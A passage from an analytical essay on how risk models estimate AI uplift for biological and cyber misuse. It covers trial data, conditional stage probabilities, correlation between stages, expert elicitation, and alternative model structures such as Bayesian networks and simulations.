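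The researchers had expected many more participants to complete the core tasks. When planning the study, they assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would do so, while specialists and forecasters surveyed predicted 12 and 27 percent. The DNA and production tasks were much harder than expected. Growing cells was easier, although people had thought it depended heavily on tacit knowledge.

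### Did success on one task go with success on another?

Hong and colleagues do not publish a table of how many people completed each combination of tasks, but their totals reveal one important combination. Participants had to succeed at the cell task before they could try the production task. Anyone who completed both the DNA task and the production task had therefore completed all three core tasks, which gives the following counts:

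| Group | Completed production, among those who completed the DNA task | Completed production, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5 of 14 (36%) | 4 of 62 (6%) |
| With AI | 4 of 12 (33%) | 10 of 65 (15%) |

In both groups, people who completed the DNA task were more likely than the others to complete the production task. If the two tasks had been independent, about four people would have completed both, but nine did. Multiplying the success rates for all three core tasks, while ignoring the entry rule, would have given a prediction of between two and three.

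| Figure for the core sequence | Internet only | With AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the three success rates | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.62 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Multiplying the separate rates thus gives a much lower success rate than the trial found, and a higher uplift ratio. Differences in ability can produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of strong and weak actors. The evidence is firmer for the success rate than for the uplift ratio, because the trial's ratio would have been almost exactly 1 if one more person in the AI group had finished.

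Part of the gap comes from the entry rule, which makes the cell and production tasks dependent by design. Dropouts explain little of the rest. The researchers counted 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as failing any task they had not completed, which correlates failures across tasks. But if the DNA and production tasks were independent, only four or five of the 128 regular attendees would be expected to complete both, and nine did.

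The quality of a participant's results on the DNA task also cannot explain the link between the DNA and production tasks, because the researchers supplied the DNA for the production task. The remaining explanations are chance or something about the participants themselves, such as skill, persistence or how well they organised their time.

The researchers' statistical models also predicted the results much better when they included a level of skill for each person, which suggests that participants differed in skill. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to complete the cell task, but the researchers did not run this analysis for the harder tasks because so few people completed them.

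When Hong and colleagues calculated how many participants they needed, they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success on the cell and production tasks. This gave expected completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, an uplift ratio of 2.15. With the same success rates on each task but no correlation, the expected completion rates would have been about 13 and 31 percent, and the expected ratio would have been 2.4.

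### How tasks can improve while the sequence does not

The chain rule shows how the AI group could do better on two of the three core tasks and still have fewer people complete all three. The internet group's completion rate is the share who completed the DNA task multiplied by the share of those people who also completed the production task, or 14/76 × 5/14. For the AI group it is 12/77 × 4/12. Dividing each factor for the AI group by the matching factor for the internet group gives:

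0.85 × 0.93 = 0.79

The production task alone has a ratio of 1.54, but this calculation should use 0.93, the ratio among people who completed the DNA task. Five more people completed the production task with AI than without it, but all of that increase came from people who did not complete the DNA task, so it did not raise the number who completed the sequence.

The DNA task was a bottleneck, and AI seems to have given little useful help with it. People in the AI group asked for materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. The models also often made errors in the detailed work the task required. Of the 22 steps, the AI group did worse only on the final step of the DNA task.

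These explanations show how the results could fit together, but they don't prove that AI has no effect on the whole sequence. With so few completions, the estimate could be 0.79 by chance even if AI had a real benefit. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but the DNA task was hard, and those who completed it with AI may differ in ability from those who completed it without. That possible difference weakens the comparison between them.

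### Why 1.4 cannot simply be multiplied by itself

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success about 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind. The model gives a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), so the estimate is compatible with no benefit.

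The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Treating 1.42 as the gain at every stage would instead give 1.42^3, or about 2.9, over three tasks and about 5.8 over five.

AI could not raise the completion rate of every task by a factor of 1.42. In the internet group, 78 percent of people completed the preparatory task, so AI could have raised that rate by a factor of at most 1.29. The estimate of 1.42 is also an average for everyone who starts a task, but multiplying ratios across tasks requires the gain among people who completed the earlier tasks. Those people are probably more skilled than average and may benefit less from AI, or they may be better at using it and benefit more. Multiplying 1.42 by itself could therefore overestimate or underestimate the total gain.

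Multiplying the gains also magnifies the uncertainty. If all three tasks had the same gain, and that gain could lie anywhere in the credible interval for a typical task, the overall ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 18.

The trial leaves out parts of a real effort that could change the ratio in either direction. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not combine the tasks into one continuous project. More capable AI models have since replaced the ones used in the trial. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

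### A small study of linked stages

In Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, participants did have to build on their own earlier work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a common, harmless procedure that took three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Each day's work depended on success the day before, so the results for the first attempt are the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires:

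| Result | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Day 1 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed Day 2, having passed Day 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed Day 3, having passed Day 2 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Passed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Also passed the final test of the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ratio between the groups falls from 3 after one attempt to 1.33 after two, a drop that retries can produce. One person in each group also passed every daily check but failed the final test, so their work had a flaw that the daily checks did not detect.

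Each group had only five people, so these figures illustrate the mechanisms but cannot establish how large their effects are. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rates in both groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on describing where and how people fail rather than on statistical significance. They also recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, which gives researchers data on every participant at every stage. But if everyone starts each segment with sound materials, the study doesn't test the hand-offs between stages.

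### Designing a test of independence

A trial could keep the advantages of both designs. Everyone would attempt Stage A of a harmless project and then have the same amount of time for Stage B. Those who failed Stage A would start Stage B with a sound result supplied by the researchers. Of those who passed, a random half would start with their own result and the other half with the supplied one.

With invented numbers, the results might be as follows:

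| Participants | Starting point for Stage B | Share who pass Stage B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Stage A (40% of the total) | Supplied by the researchers | 0.6 |
| Passed Stage A | Their own work | 0.5 |
| Failed Stage A (60% of the total) | Supplied by the researchers | 0.3 |

If success at the two stages were independent, the first and third rows would be equal. The gap between 0.6 and 0.3 shows that people who are good at Stage A are also better at Stage B. The gap between 0.6 and 0.5 shows how much people lose by building on their own imperfect work.

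An ordinary stage-by-stage test would give everyone a sound result, so it would find a pass rate of 0.42 at Stage B. Multiplying this by 0.4 gives 0.17 for the whole sequence, but the true figure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The two errors partly cancel, and researchers who measured only the total could not tell them apart.

To test whether the stages are separable, researchers could randomly assign participants to have AI at Stage A only, at Stage B only, at both or at neither, and give each person a fixed total amount of time to divide between the stages. Suppose 10% of participants complete both stages without AI, 15% do with AI only at Stage A, and 20% do with AI only at Stage B. If the gains simply multiply, 30% should complete both stages when they have AI at both (0.10 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.30). A clearly different result would show that help at one stage changes the value of help at the other. If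 people who had AI only at Stage A passed Stage B more often than people who had no AI, that would show that saved time or better work carries over.

The researchers should also record every attempt, how long it took, whether the participant returned to an earlier stage, and why some participants gave up. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend measuring recovery from failure separately from planning, troubleshooting and physical work. To study alternative routes, a trial could let some participants choose and switch among several harmless methods, and assign each of the others one method. Comparing the two groups would show how much of AI's effect comes from helping people choose.

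A test of independence can need fewer participants than a test of end-to-end success. Suppose half of the participants pass Stage A, and everyone then starts Stage B from the same supplied result. If Stage B's pass rate is 60 percent among those who passed Stage A and 40 percent among those who failed it, a trial with about 200 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A trial with the same chance of detecting a rise in end-to-end success from 5 to 10 percent would need about 430 people in each group. Testing whether AI's gains multiply would probably take even more people, since it requires comparing four groups.

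The link between stages is probably weaker among novices alone, so a trial should include people with several levels of training and report the results for each level separately. Even then, paid volunteers in a well-equipped laboratory do not have to hide or fund their work, and these pressures may link stages in ways that no harmless experiment can reproduce.

Researchers could learn more about whether the stages are independent without running a new trial. Hong and colleagues recorded which tasks each participant completed and how many attempts they made, and OpenAI has five scores for each of its 100 participants. A table showing how results on each task relate to results on the others would provide direct evidence, at least for novices in a laboratory and for people writing answers.

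## How current risk estimates handle these objections

Since 2025, several analysts have gone ahead without such data and published models of how AI changes the risk of biological or cyber attacks. Some multiply only a few broad quantities, while others keep a long list of stages and try to find better probabilities for them.

### GovAI's six parameters

GovAI's 2025 model, built by Luca Righetti, covers epidemics started deliberately by lone individuals or very small groups. It has six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who could do the laboratory work, the chance that someone capable would still be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The model uses a single success rate for the laboratory work, however many technical steps that work involves.

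Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for three groups. For the scenario with AI, Righetti assumes that future systems pass two hypothetical tests. In a randomised trial, they would raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work, and they would help produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The last column below shows each group's gain in ability multiplied by its gain in attempts.

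| Group | People | Able to do the laboratory work, without and with AI | Would try in a given year, per million | Uplift ratio for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 2 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 22 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 20 |

For all three groups together, Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent (90 percent interval 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.0 percent (0.15 to 13) if developers add no further safeguards. Six subject-matter experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, whose medians rise from 0.1 percent (0.01 to 1) to 0.6 percent (0.1 to 3.3). The uplift ratios are similar, about seven and six, but the reviewers had read Righetti's analysis, so their agreement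 is weak evidence that the analysis is structured correctly.

Each of Righetti's intervals spans a factor of 70 or more. The uplift ratio should be less uncertain, because the number of people, the chance of being stopped and the chance of an epidemic are the same with and without AI, so they largely cancel.

If an analyst pooled all 220 million people instead of separating them into three groups, and multiplied their average ability by their average willingness to try, the estimated risk without AI would be less than a third as large, and the uplift ratio would be about 20 instead of 11. The results differ because biologists with doctorates are both the most able and, per person, the most likely to try, and the pooled averages lose that connection. Both calculations leave out the chance of being stopped, which is included in the simulations that produced the published ratio of about seven.

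Using a single success rate for the laboratory work also avoids multiplying the rates for steps that depend on the same skills. A trial in which people attempt the whole sequence could estimate this rate directly, including the effects of retries, hand-offs and changes of method. Without such a trial, an expert has to account for all of these in one judgement, and readers cannot see how. When the steps are merged, readers also cannot see which ones AI makes easier, so the model is less useful for deciding where a safeguard would help.

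The model lets AI raise the number of attempts as well as the chance of success, while many uplift estimates leave out the effect on attempts. But people within a group still differ in how likely they are to try. If graduates who could do the work were ten times as likely to try as other graduates, a rate estimated for all graduates would be about nine times too low for the able ones, whose attempts are the ones that matter for risk.

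The model also gives every attack the same 20 percent chance of growing into an epidemic, whoever carries it out. If novices who succeed with AI's help do worse work than specialists, their attacks should have a lower chance, and the model overstates AI's effect. GovAI leaves other kinds of biological attack, including those by states, to separate analyses. Some of the additional attempts in the model might come from people who would otherwise have tried one of those other attacks. If so, the total risk across all scenarios would rise by less than the model implies.

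### A model that keeps the stages

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, looks for common minimum thresholds that could apply to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It keeps all six stages of its biological model and changes the probabilities that are multiplied together.

The paper conditions each stage probability on success at all earlier stages and on the actor's tier, which ranges from novices with basic scientific training to state programmes. It argues that this accounts for the correlation between stages that use the same skills. At two stages, it replaces the single probability with an OR-gate because actors may be able to substitute one route for another.

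These changes answer the objections in principle, but both need information that nobody has. Conditional probabilities capture the correlation only if experts imagine the actors who would have reached that stage. The OR-gate formula gives too high a probability if actors have the resources for only one route or lack a skill that every route requires.

The paper acknowledges much of this. It leaves open, as "contested expert judgments", whether experts' stage probabilities capture the dependence between stages and whether the two stages have enough substitutable routes to justify OR-gates. Both answers may vary with the actor's tier. For example, a state might have several workable routes where a novice has one.

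It also sets no biological threshold. No existing biological test combines coverage of the full sequence, checks by several organisations and room for AI systems to improve. There are also no expert estimates of AI's effect at each stage. The closest thing to a test of the full sequence is Anthropic's uplift trials, in which people using Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as people without AI. Those figures are close to the doubling that the paper suggests as a possible trigger, but they are ratios of scores, not of chances of success.

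The paper's cyber model also multiplies stage probabilities, but it does not condition them on the actor's tier or account for correlation between stages. For one type of attack, the product is 0.084, and varying two of the stage probabilities over plausible ranges changes it to between about 0.05 and 0.12.

This matters less than it might seem, because the paper bases its main estimates of harm for that type of attack on a test of the whole sequence. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed the full sequence in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Those results already reflect any dependence between the steps. The paper can therefore propose a cyber threshold based on whether a model ever completes the sequence. The evidence is still thin, since 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 3 to 56 percent,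 and a simulated network is easier to test than a real attack.

### Is help at the weakest stage the only help that matters?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a possible biological threshold that would apply when AI multiplies the overall probability of success by more than a set factor, such as two, in a simulation that allows for uncertainty. The gain would have to come mainly from the three stages where physical barriers and tacit knowledge are thought to be the bottleneck. The paper's rationale is that AI already does very well on tests of the informational stages, and that further gains there would leave the overall probability unchanged.

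Under the product rule, the same proportional gain at any stage has the same effect on the overall probability of success. In an invented example, an actor with a 0.2 chance of completing the informational stages and a 0.01 chance of completing the physical ones has a 0.002 chance of completing both.

| Effect of AI | Overall chance | Uplift ratio | Increase in the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
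| None | 0.002 | – | – |
| Raises the informational stages from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.008 | 4 | 0.006 |
| Doubles the physical stages from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.004 | 2 | 0.002 |

The proposed restriction would disregard the gain in the second row, although that gain adds three times as much risk as the one in the third. The restriction is also hard to justify on its own terms, because if gains at the informational stages left the overall probability unchanged, they could not raise the uplift ratio past the threshold, and there would be no need to exclude them.

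A high AI test score does not mean that people could already pass the stage without AI. If their chance of passing was 0.2 before AI and is 0.8 now, most of the possible gain has already happened, and any comparison with a world without AI should include it. Further improvement at that stage could raise the overall chance of success by at most a factor of 1.25, so the paper is right that future gains must come mostly from elsewhere.

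The weakest-stage argument is still partly right. The overall probability cannot exceed the lowest stage probability, so an actor with a 0.01 chance at the physical stages has at most a 0.01 chance overall, however good the advice at other stages. The hardest stage also has the most room for improvement, and in a mixed population, many of the extra people who pass the informational stages may fail at the physical ones. Conditioning on the actor's tier removes only part of this last effect.

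A low ceiling is less reassuring when the potential harm is large. If a successful attack killed a million people, the gain in the second row would raise the expected deaths per attempt from 2,000 to 8,000. The paper says thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm. On that basis, a gain at any stage should be judged by how much harm it adds. The paper also treats the weakest-stage argument as temporary, since new technology may be eroding the physical barriers.

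### How Murray and colleagues combine expert estimates

Both papers draw on a tradition of structured expert judgement that Murray and colleagues set out in six steps. Analysts choose representative scenarios, each with a type of actor, target and attack. They divide each scenario into factors, such as the number of actors and the probability of each stage, and estimate what each factor would be without AI. They then pick tests of AI ability relevant to each factor. Experts estimate how the factor would change if an AI system could pass tests of a given difficulty, and analysts combine the answers in a simulation.

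Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. To check whether reviewers would catch bad numbers, Murray and colleagues changed 3 of the 12 probabilities in one cyber model, and the expert who reviewed it objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and covered the model's values, not its structure.

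The method uses AND-gates, OR-gates and a "CHOICE" gate, which is for routes where taking one rules out the others. The CHOICE gate avoids applying the OR-gate formula to actors who can try only one route. Models of this kind can also include a "leak", a small probability of success by a means the analyst has not listed. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, so the objection about omitted routes still applies to their models.

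The simulation handles shared errors in the estimates better than many simulations do. In each run, it picks one expert and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. Suppose one expert gives each of three stages a 0.2 chance and another gives each 0.6. Using one expert per run gives an average of (0.2^3 + 0.6^3) / 2 = 0.112. Mixing the experts' answers stage by stage would give 0.4^3 = 0.064, because it ignores that one expert is more pessimistic throughout. But the simulation does not capture errors that all the experts share, or errors that push several of one expert's answers in the same direction.

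Analysts pay less attention to correlation between the stages themselves. Murray and colleagues explain that this correlation can be modeled by adding a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, or by using copulas, but decided against both methods in their cyber example. They also do not model the link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although they expect more people to try when success is more likely.

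*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios and asks experts to condition each stage on the previous stage only. It argues that this gives the same overall probability as conditioning on all earlier stages. The argument holds if nobody can succeed at one stage without having passed every stage before it, and if the experts keep that in mind. Otherwise the estimate can be far off. In the earlier example with five stages and 1 percent strong actors, the true chance of success was 3.3 in 1,000. If experts assess success at each stage among everyone who could pass the one before it, including those who would have failed an earlier stage, the product is only 3.3 in 100,000. Each cyber scenario covers a single type of attacker, so the error there should be smaller.

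The same study shows why analysts take shortcuts. For one scenario with ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to provide 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale, and then revise them. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. To save effort, they did not ask about AI's effect on factors that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success. This omission has little effect on accuracy, since AI could raise the chance of success for such a factor by at most 18 percent.

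### Bayesian networks and simulations

Murray and colleagues represent their models as Bayesian networks, in which a table gives each event's probability for every combination of the events and conditions that directly influence it. A network can include the shared causes that a simple product leaves out. In the example with strong and weak actors, the analyst would add a node for the actor's strength, with an arrow to each of the five stages. The analyst would then need 11 numbers: the share of strong actors, and two probabilities for each stage.

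A simple product needs only five numbers, but they must be the right conditional probabilities, and AI may change all five. With the network, the analyst changes the weak actors' chances and recalculates. The success rate at Stage 3 then falls from 59 to 37 percent, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the new figure.

The number of probabilities to estimate rises quickly with more causes. If three yes-or-no conditions, such as skill, money and secrecy, influence every stage, each stage needs eight probabilities, so five stages need 40. Experts would have to estimate the chance of success for groups that few of them have seen, such as one that is skilled but poor and careless. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also point out that standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops. Modeling a project that returns from a late stage to an earlier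 one, or a defender whose reaction to an attack changes the attacker's next move, requires an extension or a different kind of model.

| Model | What it can represent | What the analyst has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple product | One sequence of stages | The chance of passing each stage, given success at all earlier ones |
| Bayesian network | Shared causes and alternative routes | How common each cause is, and the chance at each stage for every combination of causes |
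| Markov model | Retries, returns to earlier stages and time | The chance of every possible move, including giving up or being discovered |
| Agent-based simulation | Learning, switching routes, and attackers and defenders who react to each other | Rules for how each actor decides, and how much each learns from failure |

An agent-based simulation gives each imaginary attacker and defender a set of rules, lets them act, and counts how often the attackers succeed. It can include every mechanism that critics have raised, but its results depend on the rules the analyst writes. An analyst who assumes that 80 percent of blocked attackers switch routes will find that blocking a route achieves little, but this result follows from the assumption and is not evidence that the assumption is true.

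Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values for the uncertain probabilities and runs each set through the same model. This shows how uncertain the result is if the model's structure is right. It is sometimes mistaken for a test of the structure itself, but if the model leaves out retries, every run leaves them out.

Trials of harmless projects could supply some of the missing numbers, but analysts would still have to use case studies and judgement to estimate the chance that the police discover a project or that a real group gives up.

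### The case for a simple product

More detailed models are not always more accurate. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, note that a model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Estimating those correlations can add parameters too uncertain to be worth including. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justified greater complexity, which can make an estimate look more precise while leaving it highly sensitive to poorly supported assumptions.

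A model that simply multiplies its inputs also makes disagreements easy to locate, as Mueller's list of barriers did for Allison. GovAI published its model as an online calculator so that readers could enter their own numbers and see the effect. A reader who thinks 5 percent of graduates could do the laboratory work can change that one figure. Few readers could find the assumption they dispute in a simulation with hundreds of rules.

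Murray and colleagues give another reason to use few stages. An expert who is asked whether an actor will achieve a broad goal can draw on everything they know about how actors have achieved it before, including methods the analyst would not have thought to list. If several experts estimate narrow steps instead, each may imagine a different method, and the combined estimate may not correspond to any attack that could happen.

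The weakness in this defence is that leaving out a parameter also assumes a value for it. Multiplying unconditional probabilities sets the correlation between stages to zero, and modelling only one attempt rules out a second. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. Even without data on a correlation, an analyst has reason to think it is positive, so a rough positive estimate may be better than zero.

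Analysts can keep a simple product as the main estimate and recalculate it under a few other structures. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models, because agreement between different models is reassuring and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. They add that models can differ widely on the total damage and still agree on which safeguard works best. They also suggest averaging the results, as weather forecasters do with weights based on each model's past accuracy. Models of weapons acquisition have no comparable record, so any weights would be a matter of judgement. Agreement is also less reassuring if the models all leave out the same thing, since that omission could be why they agree.

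### One set of stages under several structures

A small example shows how much a model's structure can matter. Three hypothetical stages have conditional probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and AI doubles the second to 0.4. Each row of the table changes one feature of the model. With retries, the actor can repeat the second stage until it succeeds, but each failure has a 10 percent chance of ending the project. With another route, the actor can also try an independent method of passing the second stage, which has a 0.3 chance of success. The hand-off is a transfer between stages that has a 0.3 chance of success and was left out of the plain product of the three probabilities.

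| Structure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 0.040 | 0.080 | 2 | 0.040 |
| Retries at the second stage | 0.143 | 0.174 | 1.22 | 0.031 |
| Another route through the second stage | 0.088 | 0.116 | 1.32 | 0.028 |
| An omitted hand-off | 0.012 | 0.024 | 2 | 0.012 |

Retries and alternative routes both raise the risk and lower the uplift ratio. They give the actor other ways to get past the second stage, so success there depends less on AI. Allowing retries at all three stages would raise the risk further, from 0.143 to 0.565 without AI, but the ratio would stay at 1.22 because AI still helps only with the second stage.

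The hand-off lowers the level by 70 percent but leaves the ratio at 2. The ratio would rise only if AI also made the hand-off easier.

Differences in skill can leave the ratio of success with AI to success without it unchanged or lower it, depending on whom AI helps. Suppose the average chances of success at the three stages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. A quarter of actors are skilled and have chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, while the rest have 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The overall chance of success without AI is then 0.079, about twice the product of the averages. If AI doubles everyone's chance at the second stage, the ratio is still 2. If AI doubles the average at that stage by helping only the less skilled, the ratio is 1.3. A test that reported only the average success rate at the second stage would give the same result in both cases.

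Saved effort has the opposite effect. If AI's help with the second stage frees enough time to raise the chance of success at the third from 0.4 to 0.5, the overall chance with AI is 0.10 and the ratio is 2.5. The risk without AI stays at 0.04, so checking that figure against history or expert opinion would not reveal that the estimate leaves out saved effort.

If the number of projects and the damage from each success stay the same, the additional harm from AI depends on the increase in the chance of success, shown in the last column of the table. This increase differs between the rows by a factor of about 3.3, compared with a factor of twelve for the chance of success without AI. With retries, the chance without AI is more than three times that of the plain product, but AI increases it by slightly less.

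Errors can also cancel out in the estimated level of risk but still distort the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it. With both the retries and the hand-off included, the chance of success is 0.043 without AI and 0.052 with it. An analyst who left out both would estimate the risk without AI at 0.040, which is close, but would report that AI doubles the risk when the actual increase is 22 percent.
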